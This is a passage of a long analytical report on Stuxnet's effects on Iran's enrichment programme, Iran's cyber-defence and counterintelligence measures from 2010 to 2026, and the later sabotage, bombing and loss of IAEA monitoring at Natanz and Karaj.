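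The code may not have been the only cause of the decline in A26, which had begun by 12 August 2009, seven weeks after the attackers compiled the first version that changed the centrifuges' speed. Albright and colleagues thought the code could have taken months to get from an infected office computer to the controllers, so either it travelled faster or Iran stopped feeding the first two cascades for some other reason. They also considered whether A26 was the first module Iran had built from its own, possibly faulty, parts. But Iran said it had also made the centrifuges in the plant's first module. If that was false, Khan's network must have supplied up to 2,500 more centrifuges than anyone has admitted, and they found no evidence that it did.

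Kamiński cites press reports of separate sabotage, in which the CIA used a family of Swiss engineers to supply faulty power units that caused an explosion at Natanz and destroyed about 50 centrifuges. The valve attack may also have done damage before the speed attack began. The Institute for Science and International Security noticed that average output per machine fell sharply in late 2008 and early 2009, although the number of machines enriching hardly changed. It called the link between this drop and Stuxnet preliminary.

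Some centrifuges stood idle because Iran was being careful. The institute reported in February 2011 that Iran had shut down many of them, which probably limited further damage. Whether a working centrifuge that Iran was afraid to run counts as damaged depends on the definition. The halt of November 2010 is also hard to classify. On 16 November Iran was feeding no cascades, and by 22 November it said it was feeding 28. Albright and colleagues could not tell whether the code had forced the shutdown or Iran had stopped the plant to clean its computers.

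### From machines to months

Any estimate of the delay depends on an assumption about what Iran would have done without Stuxnet, so people who agree on the number of broken centrifuges could still disagree about how much time Iran lost.

The table shows no lost time in Iran's total output of enriched uranium, but the number of centrifuges enriching was set back by about a year and a half. Iran had 4,920 enriching in May 2009 and only 3,936 a year later, according to the IAEA (2010). It did not pass its May 2009 number until some time between November 2010 and February 2011.

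The loss can also be estimated from what the missing machines would have made. In 2010 each enriching centrifuge produced roughly 30 grams a month. At that rate, the 984 machines in the six A26 cascades that Iran stopped feeding between June and November 2009 would have made about 350 kilograms in a year, as much as the rest of the plant made in three months. If Iran would have fed all 8,692 of its centrifuges without the attack, the loss over a year rises to about 1,700 kilograms, which is more than a year's production. This is a high estimate, since even in the summer of 2011 Iran was using only about 6,000 of its 8,000 machines.

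Published estimates cover much the same range. Langner's figure of up to two years is the longest. Albright and others wrote in 2012 that the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges could have delayed the programme by about a year. Kamiński quotes this but, a few lines later, states the one-year delay as fact. In a February 2011 report quoted by Dawn, the Institute for Science and International Security found that the code had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow the plant's expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. That finding fits the inspectors' counts better than any single figure for months lost.

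The institute also thought the attack had used up a limited supply of replacement centrifuges, whereas Langner believed Iran had plenty. He put the stock at 5,000 machines in the summer of 2010, but these may have been mostly idle centrifuges already installed in the halls, since the IAEA's counts imply about that many. Experts close to the agency told Albright and Walrond that sanctions had left Iran short of the special steel for the rotors' bellows. If so, losing a thousand machines reduced how large the plant could eventually become, even though the running cascades hardly suffered.

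Gregory Jones, writing for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, rejected the idea of any delay. He calculated that Iran was enriching 60 percent faster in early 2011 than in 2009, "when these cyber attacks supposedly took place". His calculation is right, but 2009 is a poor baseline. If the attacks worked at all, they had already reduced output that year, so a recovery would look like growth.

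### The argument that Iran gained

Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, went further than Jones. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), she called the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and concluded that the attack may have benefited Iran. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she found many claims that the code had crippled the plant but little that anyone could verify. Production rose in the year after Stuxnet was discovered. The attack also exposed weaknesses that Iran might otherwise have missed, according to a Telegraph report quoted by Datamation. Barzashka argued that other governments, meanwhile, believed Iran's programme had been set back.

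The evidence is circumstantial, because neither Iran nor the attackers have released records from the controllers, but several pieces of it agree. Centrifuges failed in unusual numbers within months of the attackers infecting computers at the plant's contractors, and Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused trouble for some of the centrifuges.

Her point about rising production is weaker, because Iran was already expanding fast in the spring of 2009 and production should be compared with what it would have been without the attack. The number of machines enriching did grow after early 2010, and by November 2011 Iran declared that it was feeding 37 of its 54 cascades (IAEA, 2011). But for most of 2010 this growth only made up for earlier losses. The poor yields of 2011 also show that the attack did not lead Iran to run the plant better. Iran did gain a chance to find the code and improve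 its security, but only because the attack was exposed.

Barzashka also thought the timing was bad. In a passage quoted by Firstpost, she wrote that a cyberattack could have gained valuable time if Iran had begun to make weapons-grade uranium, but that it was not about to do so in 2009 or 2010. The criticism is fair, though Stuxnet would have been badly suited to such an emergency. Jones calculated that Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about 65 days. The speed attack struck about once every 27 days, so it would have struck only two or three times in that period. To save Stuxnet for that moment, the attackers would have needed more destructive code and would have had to keep it hidden inside the plant, perhaps for years.

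### What the attackers paid

Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* responds to the "Cyber Revolution" thesis, which holds that the internet gives militarily weaker actors an advantage over strong ones. The attack's modest results are part of his case. Two of the world's most capable intelligence services spent years preparing Stuxnet, but at best it produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself", according to a line quoted by the Cato Institute.

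The costs to each side are hard to compare. If Stuxnet cost one to two billion dollars to develop, which is disputed, the attackers spent one to two million dollars for every centrifuge destroyed. Even a tenth of that would be at least 100,000 dollars per centrifuge. Iran's costs include the enriched uranium it did not make and the months its engineers spent looking for faults, and there is no reliable figure for either. The attackers probably spent more than they cost Iran, but they may still have thought it a bargain, since the alternative they had in mind was an air campaign.

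### Doubt, Israel and time to negotiate

Defenders of the operation often say that its real effects were indirect, including its effect on morale. Hayden wrote that Iran was building knowledge, technology and self-confidence at Natanz, and an anonymous participant told Sanger that the failures were meant to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid, which is what happened". Both were on the American side and could not easily know what the engineers felt. Iran's behaviour suggests that its leaders, at least, were not much discouraged. Iran kept installing centrifuges throughout the autumn of 2009, and on 9 February 2010, just after its worst losses, it began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent at the pilot plant next door.

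However long it delayed Iran, the operation could have helped to hold off an Israeli air strike, as Kamiński claims, if Israeli leaders believed that the attacks were working. Barzashka objected to this belief because governments that thought Iran had been set back might do less to stop its nuclear program. The same mistaken belief could therefore have helped Iran and prevented a war. Kamiński also cites claims that Mossad killed Iranian scientists and caused a series of explosions at nuclear sites after 2010, so the code was probably not Israel's only alternative to an air strike.

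The dates give little support to the claim that the attack bought time for diplomacy. A delay of one or two years, starting in late 2009, would have ended by the end of 2011, about two years before Iran agreed to freeze parts of its programme in the interim agreement of November 2013. By 2013, according to the Cato Institute, Iran's enriched uranium had grown from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271. If the six idle cascades in A26 had kept working until early 2011, Iran would have made perhaps another 500 kilograms, or six percent more, which would probably not have changed what either side could demand.

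## Iran's domestic control systems and counterintelligence, 2010 to 2026

Iran began cleaning its computers and looking for spies before it publicly admitted any damage. According to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, Iranian reports in September 2010 described atomic energy organisation officials scrambling to contain Stuxnet. In October the intelligence minister, Heydar Moslehi, announced the arrest of several "nuclear spies" who he said had worked against the nuclear programme through cyberspace. He didn't say how many people his agents had arrested or when, according to AFP's *Iran says arrested Stuxnet 'spies'*.

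Later that month Moslehi said the arrests had nothing to do with Stuxnet, as The Register's *Iran* (2010) reported. He may have been holding spies who had done something else, or have wanted to reassure the public and then found he couldn't support the claim. He had not produced anyone who carried the code. If the Dutch press accounts are right, the search came too late, because the AIVD's agent had entered Natanz three years earlier.

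The sanctions made the clean-up harder. Iranian specialists tested commercial security products against several variants of Stuxnet and concluded that none was good enough, according to Control Global's *Control Exclusive*. They had to use trial versions of some products, downloaded from the makers' websites, because they couldn't get the originals in Iran.

### An organisation built for air raids

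The Passive Defense Organization, which took charge of protecting Iran's plants from cyberattack, was older than Stuxnet. Iran founded it in October 2003, after the American invasion of Iraq, to help the country's infrastructure survive a war. Its duties include designing and hardening nuclear sites and guarding them from outside. According to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Passive Defense Organization*, its planners drew on the war with Iraq in the 1980s and expected an enemy to use bombs. In October 2011 the armed forces' general staff set up a Cyber Defense Headquarters and put the organisation in charge of it.

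Some writers describe a Cyber Defense Command, apparently the same body, but they disagree about its job. The Washington Institute says it detects and stops threats to national infrastructure. Freilich (2024), in *The Iranian Cyber Threat*, says it coordinates the regular military's cyber operations, while the Passive Defense Organization itself is responsible for infrastructure.

In March 2012 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, created the Supreme Council of Cyberspace above all of these. He decreed that its orders would have the force of law and told it to keep "constant and comprehensive monitoring" over cyberspace, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran’s supreme leader calls for new Internet oversight council* (2012) reported. The council has 27 members. The president chairs it, but Khamenei chose most of the others, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Khamenei consolidates control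 over internet policy*. A National Cyber Center coordinates the work of the agencies below it.

Stuxnet was only one reason for this. Freilich gives equal weight to the protests after the 2009 election, which the opposition had organised online. Iran also faced new attacks in April 2012, when the malware Flame and Wiper hit its oil industry, as Anderson and Sadjadpour record in a study for the Carnegie Endowment. The Cipher Brief's *A second tier cyber power* says only that Stuxnet gave impetus to efforts already under way.

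The mixture of motives affected what the new bodies did. By 2016 Iran was reportedly spending more than a billion dollars a year on its cyber capabilities, including hacking abroad and watching its own citizens. The Passive Defense Organization's budget was 34 million dollars in about 2018, and it also had to cover chemical, biological and radioactive threats. Other agencies paid for many of its projects, so the gap was smaller than these figures suggest. The organisation's cyber headquarters also coordinated the surveillance of Iranians online, and the organisation's head, Brigadier General Gholamreza Jalali, blamed the messaging service Telegram for instigating protests.

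### What officials claimed and what they admitted

Jalali claimed that Iran's nuclear facilities were immune to cyberattack, according to CircleID's *Our Nuclear Facilities are Cyberattack-Proof, Claims Iran*. Such claims need more support than an official's word. For example, a provincial civil defence official announced that skilled hackers had helped stop a "Stuxnet-like" virus in factories in Hormuzgan, but SecurityWeek then updated its story to add that an Iranian official denied that anyone had repelled such an attack.

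Jalali's later statements are more believable because they were embarrassing to him. In May 2015, he said Iran had a technological gap in cyber defence, according to *Iran says suffering technological gap in cyber defense* (Sepahvand, 2015). He also complained that the foreign and defence ministries would not treat a recent cyberattack on Natanz as a threat. In November 2020, ten years after Stuxnet was discovered, he announced a plan for preventive cyber defence at nearly 150 sites. Press TV's *Iran to extend cyber defense to industrial sites* (2020) reported that the plan still needed approval from the National Cyberspace Center. At the meeting where he announced the plan, an official responsible for industrial estates said precautions were absolutely necessary at 900 sites, so the plan would have covered at most a sixth of them.

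Outsiders have found little improvement since. Filterwatch's *A Cyber Power That Wasn’t* (2024) judged that Iran remained open to attack despite heavy spending on offence. After the war with Israel in June 2025, Khorrami's *Digital frontlines* (2025) called Iran's defences "critically weak" and cited Iranian specialists who agreed. One blamed mismanagement and the widespread use of cracked software (pirated copies with the licence check removed). Users of cracked software often can't get the maker's security updates and don't know what else the pirates changed. Another specialist blamed sanctions, confused regulation and institutional inertia. But most of this evidence concerns banks, fuel stations and ordinary networks. A nuclear plant could be much better protected, and Iran would have good reason to keep those protections secret.

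### Who makes Iranian controllers

Iran also responded with indigenization, replacing foreign equipment and software with domestic versions. This went furthest with the internet. From 2009 the government told companies to move their network activity to servers inside Iran, and it declared the resulting National Information Network complete in 2016. Iran reportedly built its own email service, search engine and operating system for the network.

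The network lets the government cut the country off from abroad while some domestic services keep running. The government did this for a week in 2019. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* reported that Iran's internet was mostly shut down during the war of 2026, as it had been in June 2025. The 2025 blackout also stopped some Iranians from receiving warnings of Israeli strikes, according to Khorrami. The ability to disconnect the country adds little protection to a plant like Natanz, which had kept its controls off the internet from the start.

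Replacing the industrial controllers would matter more. Hojatullah Torabi runs a company in a science park at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran and says it is Iran's only maker of these controllers. The company has worked in the field since 2003 and began producing remote terminal units in 2013. These devices let a distant control room monitor equipment and switch it on or off. The company's main customers build electrical substations. Torabi says in ANA's *Iranian Researchers Locally Manufacture Controller Devices for Power Substations* that these customers all wanted foreign brands at first and that his company had to win their trust.

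Another Iranian company makes a distributed control system, which links many controllers across a large plant. Its marketing manager said the system was running in more than 20 refineries and petrochemical plants, with some of it in use for over ten years, according to *Iran-Made Smart Control System Installed in 20 Refineries, Petrochemical Plants* (2025), from the Iranian news agency ANA. He also said the Russian oil and gas industry was its main user and bought about 40 percent of what it needed from the company. That is a very large share for a little-known exporter, and ANA cites no Russian source for the figure.

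The largest of these firms is probably MAPNA Electric & Control, which supplies the controls for gas and steam turbines. It started in 2004 with 12 specialists and now has more than 400 staff, according to the EtherCAT Technology Group's *MAPNA Electric & Control, Engineering & Manufacturing (MECO)*. In 2001 its parent company began signing licensing and technology-transfer agreements that covered control systems as well as turbines. The firm also belongs to the EtherCAT group, an international body for a standard that connects machines to their controllers. So at least part of this Iranian industry grew out of foreign designs and still follows foreign standards.

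Some Iranian companies openly copy foreign equipment. In ANA's *Iran Gains Self-Sufficiency in Production of Practical Electrical Controllers* (2025), the head of one firm says it "indigenized" a German company's valve controller because sanctions prevented Iran from importing it. An attacker who knows the original already knows much about the copy. If the German design has a security flaw, the copy may have it too, and the German company won't send the Iranian firm a fix.

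None of these manufacturers says in the ANA reports where it gets its chips. Their controllers could combine Iranian circuit boards and software with imported processors, and the makers would then depend on the same dealers as everyone else. None of them claims a nuclear plant as a customer, though Iran might well keep such a contract secret.

### Foreign equipment that stayed

There is better evidence that Iran kept using foreign controllers. In May 2019 the communications minister, Mohammad Javad Azari Jahromi, announced that Iranian university scientists had built a firewall to protect industrial systems against Stuxnet-style sabotage (Reuters, *Iran builds firewall against Stuxnet computer virus*, 2019). Iran News Daily quoted him as saying that it was already installed on all control systems "operating under the Siemens brand". This implies that, nine years after Stuxnet was discovered,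 Siemens equipment was still common enough in Iran to be protected first.

Other industries kept their old systems running. At a petrochemical plant in Mahshahr, Iranian engineers updated a control system made by the American company Emerson. BE Digest's *Iranian Experts Break Another US Monopoly in Petchem Industry* presented the update as a national success. The engineers had learned to maintain a foreign system without its maker, which is cheaper than replacing it but leaves the same equipment in place.

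In a paper for an Iranian nuclear conference, Shateri Khaki, Kazemi and colleagues, some of them from Iran's nuclear research institute, similarly described a computer-controlled vacuum laboratory for imitating processes in the upper atmosphere. Its main controller was a Delta model, apparently from the Taiwanese brand. They chose it because it suited the number of sensors and the type of signal. The laboratory was very different from an enrichment hall, so the paper shows only that people in Iran's nuclear institutions could still buy foreign controllers and saw no objection to naming them in public.

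Iran also looked for other foreign suppliers. In 2016 it agreed with Russia to counter Western dominance in software, which Freilich reads as a possible sign that Iran wanted to replace Windows and Office. The Revolutionary Guards' cyber defence system, which may have entered use in 2015, was reportedly built with help from Russia and perhaps China. The NSA would find it harder to influence a Russian program through its maker, but Iran would have to trust Russia instead.

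### What an Iranian controller would have changed

If Natanz had run on Iranian controllers in 2007, the attackers would have lost some valuable help. Germany reportedly supplied technical details of the Siemens models, which an Iranian maker would not have done willingly. The attackers could also buy Siemens controllers to practise on, but they would have had to steal an Iranian one or find one that had been exported. They would have needed new code to alter the controllers' programs, because Stuxnet worked through Siemens' own engineering software. Nobody could have tampered with the finished controllers on their way into Iran, although the chips inside them would still have been imported.

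However, most of what the attackers knew about Natanz had nothing to do with Siemens. They needed to know the layout of the cascades, the labels on the valves and the speed at which a rotor breaks, regardless of who made the controllers. If the controllers had been Iranian, the engineers would probably still have programmed them on Windows laptops, so the Windows flaws would have been just as useful for reaching them. An agent with access to the plant could also have carried in code for an Iranian controller as easily as for a German one.

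Some of the frequency converters Stuxnet looked for came from Fararo Paya, a company in Tehran. Outsiders knew little about the company, but the attackers had learned to recognise its converters. Given more time, they could probably have learned to recognise an Iranian-made controller too.

A domestic manufacturer also gives foreign intelligence services a new target. The five companies in Iran that the attackers infected in 2009 and 2010 were valuable for what they knew and whom they served. A company that made the plant's controllers would know more than any of them. If Torabi's company is really the only one of its kind, a foreign service could easily identify it.

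Fewer people would find the flaws in an Iranian controller than in a Siemens one. Siemens sells to thousands of plants, whose engineers report faults, and independent researchers study its controllers because a flaw could affect many of those plants. Such researchers discovered Stuxnet and worked out its target. They might never have seen code written for a controller used only in a few Iranian plants. Iran would then have had to rely on its own specialists, who had not found the valve attack.

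The firewall has a similar limit, because it blocks only the network traffic that its rules forbid. At Natanz, an engineer's own laptop loaded the altered program using the proper software, which a simple firewall would treat as ordinary maintenance. Instruments that bypass the controller would be a better remedy, whoever made the controller.

### Tampered parts, real and alleged

Iranian officials have reported a long series of sabotaged imports. Alaeddin Boroujerdi, a prominent member of parliament, said that experts had removed explosives from equipment bought for the nuclear programme, and Radio Zamaneh's *Iranian official accuses Siemens of sabotage attempt* quotes him as demanding an answer from the company. Fox News' *Iran accuses Siemens of nuclear sabotage* reports that Siemens denied the accusation and said its nuclear division had done no business with Iran since the 1979 revolution.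 Both sides may have believed what they said, because Iran bought much of its equipment through intermediaries, and any of them, or someone who had infiltrated one, could have opened a Siemens product after it left the factory.

In March 2014 Asghar Zarean, who was in charge of security at Iran's atomic energy organisation, said someone had tampered with pumps for the unfinished reactor at Arak. He said this was one of several sabotage attempts that Iran had foiled in recent months (Reuters' *Iran says it foiled sabotage attempt on Arak reactor* (2014)). According to Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency, he also said the contractor who imported the pumps hadn't known about the tampering. Questioning the contractor or checking his loyalty would therefore have revealed nothing, so somebody had to examine the pumps.

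That August Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the atomic energy organisation, opened an exhibition in Tehran on the sabotage of industrial equipment, which MEMRI's *Iranian Nuclear Chief Salehi* (2014) recorded from Iranian television. Apparently at the same event, Zarean told reporters that his staff had found malware in a new uranium conversion plant before it started up, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Iran reports sabotage attempt at uranium plant*. When journalists visited a few days later, he showed them modems and pumps from Western and Asian manufacturers that he "said had been deliberately tampered with", according to Associated Press' *AP Interview* (2014). His experts also demonstrated a system that they said detected attacks as they happened, but didn't explain what it could do.

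Researchers at King's College London studied photographs of the exhibits to learn about Iran's illegal purchasing. King's College London's *Sabotage?* (2014) describes the exhibition as one of "allegedly sabotaged" equipment. The researchers corrected their first report twice, because a photograph they had thought was new came from a 2012 exhibition and the "pumps" were probably centrifugal separators. If specialists could misidentify the objects, they couldn't tell from photographs whether anyone had tampered with them.

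In January 2015, Zarean also said Iran had foiled an attempt to sabotage tanks used to carry heavy water (Associated Press' *Iran foils sabotage attempt involving tanks used for transporting heavy water* (2015)). Iran was negotiating over its programme at the time and benefited from presenting itself as a victim. Nobody outside Iran has confirmed any of these cases by examining the parts. Some are probably true, though, because foreign services had reportedly sabotaged power supplies and converters for the programme before Stuxnet became known.

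The best evidence came ten years later, in January 2025, when Mohammad Javad Zarif, a vice president and former foreign minister, complained in an interview that sanctions forced Iran to buy through chains of dealers instead of directly from a factory. He said that if Israel infiltrated one dealer, it could install anything. He gave the example of a centrifuge platform in which, he said, the Israelis had hidden explosives.

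Reports of the interview differ on whether the explosives went off. ABC News' *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges* connects Zarif's remark with the explosions at Natanz in 2020 and 2021, because Israeli television had described explosives hidden in the marble bases of centrifuges. But Zarif gave no date. In the fuller translation published by Iran International (2025), he says that Iranian staff detected the explosives, and the outlet took this to be a previously unknown attack. If so, the inspection of incoming parts worked at least once. It would also mean that Israel tried the method more than once and that another shipment got through.

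An inspector can find explosives by opening the equipment, but altered software or a weakened bearing is much harder to recognise, particularly for a buyer who can't ask the manufacturer what the part should look like.

### Watching the staff

Zarean told the Associated Press that foreign services approached Iranian nuclear experts travelling abroad, and that the experts reported the contact to their superiors when they returned. He didn't say how often this happened or where. Experts who reported an approach had either not accepted it or wanted to appear not to have accepted it.

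Iran also watched people at work. In October 2013 Salehi announced that the authorities had arrested four people inside a nuclear facility, and he accused them of planning sabotage. He said the authorities had waited for the right time to make the arrests: "We let them do their activity to some extent" (GBH, *Iran says it has arrested 4 in nuclear sabotage plot*, 2013). Counterintelligence services commonly delay arrests because a suspect left alone may lead investigators to his contacts. Waiting is risky in a plant full of fragile machines, and Salehi's account implies that security staff were confident they could step in before anything broke.

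A year later the intelligence minister announced the arrest of suspected agents in Bushehr province, near the nuclear power station. He accused them of surveillance and gathering intelligence for foreigners, according to *Iran Arrests 'Spies' Near Bushehr Nuclear Plant* (2014). Neither he nor Salehi published evidence, so outsiders can't tell how many of those arrested were spies. This makes the number of arrests a poor measure of how well the precautions worked.

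An anonymous person paid a group of men to set fire to a secret workshop of Iran's atomic energy organisation and film it. Nine of them tied up the guard and burned some of the equipment. According to Iran International's *How A Secret Atomic Workshop In Iran Went Up In Flames*, they didn't know what the place was. Prosecutors accused them of acting against national security by cooperating with Israel. Checks on nuclear staff would not have stopped them, since none of them worked there. The site's secrecy may even have made it easier to attack, because heavy guarding would have attracted attention, and the men might have refused if they had known whose building it was.

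Iran also came to suspect international inspectors. In September 2012 Fereydoun Abbasi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told IAEA members that explosives had cut the power lines to the underground plant at Fordow. An inspector had asked for an unannounced visit early the next morning, and Abbasi wondered aloud whether the two were connected, as DW's *Iran suggests sabotage at IAEA* (2012) reports.

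### What the precautions cost

Some of the specialists Freilich cites believe that Iran suffers from a severe brain drain, while others point to its large investments in universities. In the late 2010s about 18 percent of students were reportedly studying computer science, and the state used military service to steer the best graduates into its security agencies. Khorrami thinks the government drives talent away by taking over successful companies. His example is Digikala, the country's largest online shop, whose founders had to give up control to an investment fund linked to the supreme leader's office. A programmer who expects the same treatment has less reason to start a company that makes controllers.

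No manufacturer has published failure rates that would show how much worse domestic controllers are than Siemens's. Torabi's customers evidently expected them to be worse. But he says power companies had previously sent people to operate the substations by hand, so even a mediocre domestic controller could improve on what sanctions had left them with.

The fear Stuxnet caused is even harder to measure. Kamiński cites Albright and others, who judged that it made Iran deeply paranoid, and another writer, who held that it made the authorities doubt their ability to build a weapon. Zero Day argues that Stuxnet kept having an effect after its discovery, because engineers could now suspect sabotage behind every glitch. Centrifuges at Natanz often broke without sabotage, so engineers would have had many failures to be suspicious about. But the suspicion was also useful to Iran, since engineers might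 have found the valve attack if they had looked for sabotage in 2008.

By inspectors' counts, about 2,000 installed centrifuges were not enriching in the summer of 2011, when fear should have been at its height. Each working machine then produced roughly 25 grams of enriched uranium hexafluoride a month, so the idle ones would have produced about 600 kilograms in a year. The six cascades that Iran stopped feeding in 2009 would have produced about 350 kilograms in a year. If caution kept just over half of the idle machines out of use, it reduced Iran's output by roughly as much as the loss of those cascades.

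Caution probably accounted for much less than that. A quarter of the installed machines were idle, but the share had been 29 percent in February 2009, before anyone in Iran knew of the code. Iran had always installed centrifuges long before it used them. The halt of November 2010 may have been a precaution, but it began after 5 November and was over by the 22nd, so at the normal rate of production Iran lost at most about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium. Measured by enriched uranium alone, caution slowed the programme less than sabotage did. These figures leave out the hours that engineers spent checking sound equipment and the people who chose to work elsewhere.

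## Later attacks on Natanz and the breakdown of inspection, 2012 to 2026

Explosives and bombs did the worst damage at Natanz after 2010, and firewalls and Iranian-made controllers could not stop them. The attacks also helped end most international inspection of the programme, because Iran came to suspect that inspectors were helping the attackers.

### Explosives and a drone, 2020 and 2021

In July 2020 a fire broke out in the hall at Natanz where Iran assembled its centrifuges. CSIS says sabotage was the likely cause. In April 2021 an explosion cut off the electricity to the enrichment halls, and Iran blamed Israel. A sudden power cut affects a centrifuge in much the same way as Stuxnet's command to slow almost to a stop. The attackers had to know where the power supply was and how to knock out any backup, but not how Iran had arranged its cascades or labelled its valves.

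Nobody has published physical evidence of how the explosives got in. The Israeli television report of explosives in centrifuge bases and Zarif's remark about dealers both suggest that imported equipment was tampered with. Iranian state television named a suspect in the April attack and said he had fled the country, which suggests an insider. Both accounts could be right, since an employee could have set off charges that arrived inside the equipment.

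The next attack, on 23 June 2021, targeted a workshop at Karaj, about 50 kilometres from Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Iranian officials said air defences had prevented serious damage, but an analyst quoted in Israel Hayom's *Iran blames Israel for terrorist attack on Kharaj city centrifuge parts plant* (2021) said a satellite image from 1 July contradicted this. A photo caption in Iran International's *Iran Allows IAEA Access To Nuclear Workshop, Tehran Website Says* (2021) calls the incident a drone attack. The caption is weak evidence, but it fits the officials' mention of air defences. If drones were used, the attackers did not need anyone inside the workshop.

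In response to the fire, Salehi said Iran would build a larger assembly hall "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz", and work began that year at Pickaxe Mountain, a mile south of the enrichment plant. Analysts disagree about whether the work has since sped up. CSIS compared satellite images from June and September 2025 and concluded that Iran had stepped up construction and walled off the site. In *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025) saw the late stages of an existing project and no acceleration.

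### Why the attackers stopped hiding

Stuxnet went unnoticed for nearly three years, but an Iranian news site reported attempted sabotage at Karaj the day after the attack. By then Iran's engineers had reason to suspect sabotage whenever something failed, so attackers gained less from disguising damage as bad luck. Explosives are cheaper than malware like Stuxnet and act at once, but each explosion warns the victim, who can then close the route the attackers used. Iran could inspect centrifuge bases after 2020, and it moved its assembly work under a mountain.

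None of this stopped the programme from growing. The number of installed centrifuges more than doubled after 2009. By June 2025 Iran had more than 20,000 at three plants, including newer models, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It was also enriching some uranium to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

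Stuxnet had lost most of its usefulness by 2011, about four years after it entered the plant. It may not be typical of covert sabotage, since outsiders know only about the operations that someone discovered. Code that nobody has found could still be working, and fast16 went unexplained for about twenty years. But if any such code was running in Iran's enrichment plants, it did not slow them enough to satisfy Israel or the United States, which turned to bombing.

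### Open bombing

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Bombs destroyed the above-ground part of the Natanz pilot plant, and the IAEA saw signs of direct hits on the underground halls of the main plant. The attacks also destroyed two buildings at Karaj. They required far less knowledge of the plants than Stuxnet did.

Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that the strikes destroyed or disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges. Stuxnet probably broke about 1,000. The institute's figure covers every centrifuge installed at the three sites, but nobody outside Iran has been able to count the broken ones. The IAEA has had to judge the state of the underground halls from satellite images.

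The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, beginning a war that was still going on in November. According to the IAEA, the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz had been damaged by 3 March, and later that month Iran told the agency of further attacks on the site. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council on 27 October that the agency had not identified any attempt to repair the damaged facilities. He could not rule out work underground, because inspectors could not enter the facilities.

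Bombing seems to have stopped enrichment at Iran's known plants, which covert sabotage never did for long. But Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent in June 2025, and nobody outside the country has verified where it is now. Some of it was in a tunnel complex at Esfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) also lists Fordow, an older tunnel at Natanz and Pickaxe Mountain as places where enriched uranium may be buried. Iran began digging the Pickaxe Mountain site after the sabotage of 2020.

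### The cameras at Karaj

Iranian officials had voiced suspicion of inspectors since at least 2012, when Fereydoun Abbasi hinted that an inspector's request was linked to the explosion at Fordow. His only evidence was the timing. Iran still accepted the nuclear agreement of 2015, under which the IAEA monitored it closely from January 2016.

Inspectors then lost some of their access because the agreement began to break down, which had little to do with sabotage. The United States left it in May 2018, and Iran began dropping its own commitments a year later. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information about a country's nuclear work and access to places beyond its declared facilities.

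The attack on Karaj four months later destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras in the workshop, and Iran took all four down, according to Israel Hayom's *IAEA Iran moves centrifuge parts production out of disputed site* (2022). When inspectors finally examined the cameras on 4 September, one was missing its data storage unit, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*.

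Mohammad Eslami, the new head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, gave more than one explanation. In September he said the cameras were no longer necessary because the other parties to the 2015 agreement had not kept their commitments, according to The Pioneer's *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*. In October he said the attackers had deliberately targeted the cameras, and hinted that Israel wanted to damage Iran's relations with the IAEA. By November Iran was investigating whether "the terrorists" had used the cameras to launch the attack, NDTV reported. The last two explanations are hard to reconcile, because saboteurs who were getting pictures from the cameras would have had little reason to destroy them.

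Grossi rejected the accusation "categorically" and later called it absurd. According to SpaceWar, he said the cameras were tamper-proof and could not transmit data once installed. If so, nobody could have watched the workshop through them from outside. Someone could in principle have studied stored recordings, but Iran had been withholding those from the agency since February. Daily Sabah (2021) noted that Tehran had offered no evidence for its claim.

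The IAEA and Iran settled the immediate dispute in December 2021. The IAEA agreed to give Iran's security and judicial officials a sample camera to analyse with inspectors present, and Iran agreed to let the agency install new cameras, according to the IAEA (2021). This was a sensible way to deal with the accusation, because Iran could check the equipment for itself. The agreement did not establish what had happened to the missing recording. An Iranian official said the attack had destroyed the camera's memory, according to Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021), but Grossi doubted it.

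The new cameras did not restore the agency's knowledge for long. Iran moved the workshop's equipment to Natanz and told the IAEA that it would make centrifuge parts at Esfahan. According to Crisis Group, the agency couldn't confirm whether production at Esfahan had started, because Iran would not hand over the cameras' memory cards until the 2015 agreement came back into force. In June 2022, Iran removed all the monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under that agreement. The IAEA lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that inspectors use to confirm that nothing has gone missing between visits. It no longer knew how many centrifuges and rotors Iran was making, and it does not expect to recover that record.

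Nobody has shown that the cameras helped the saboteurs. There is much better evidence that sabotage harmed monitoring at Karaj, where the attack destroyed a camera and gave Iran a reason to remove the rest. It is harder to say how much of Iran's later obstruction came from real fear, since Iran was also withholding recordings as leverage in the dispute over the 2015 agreement.

### The suspension of 2025

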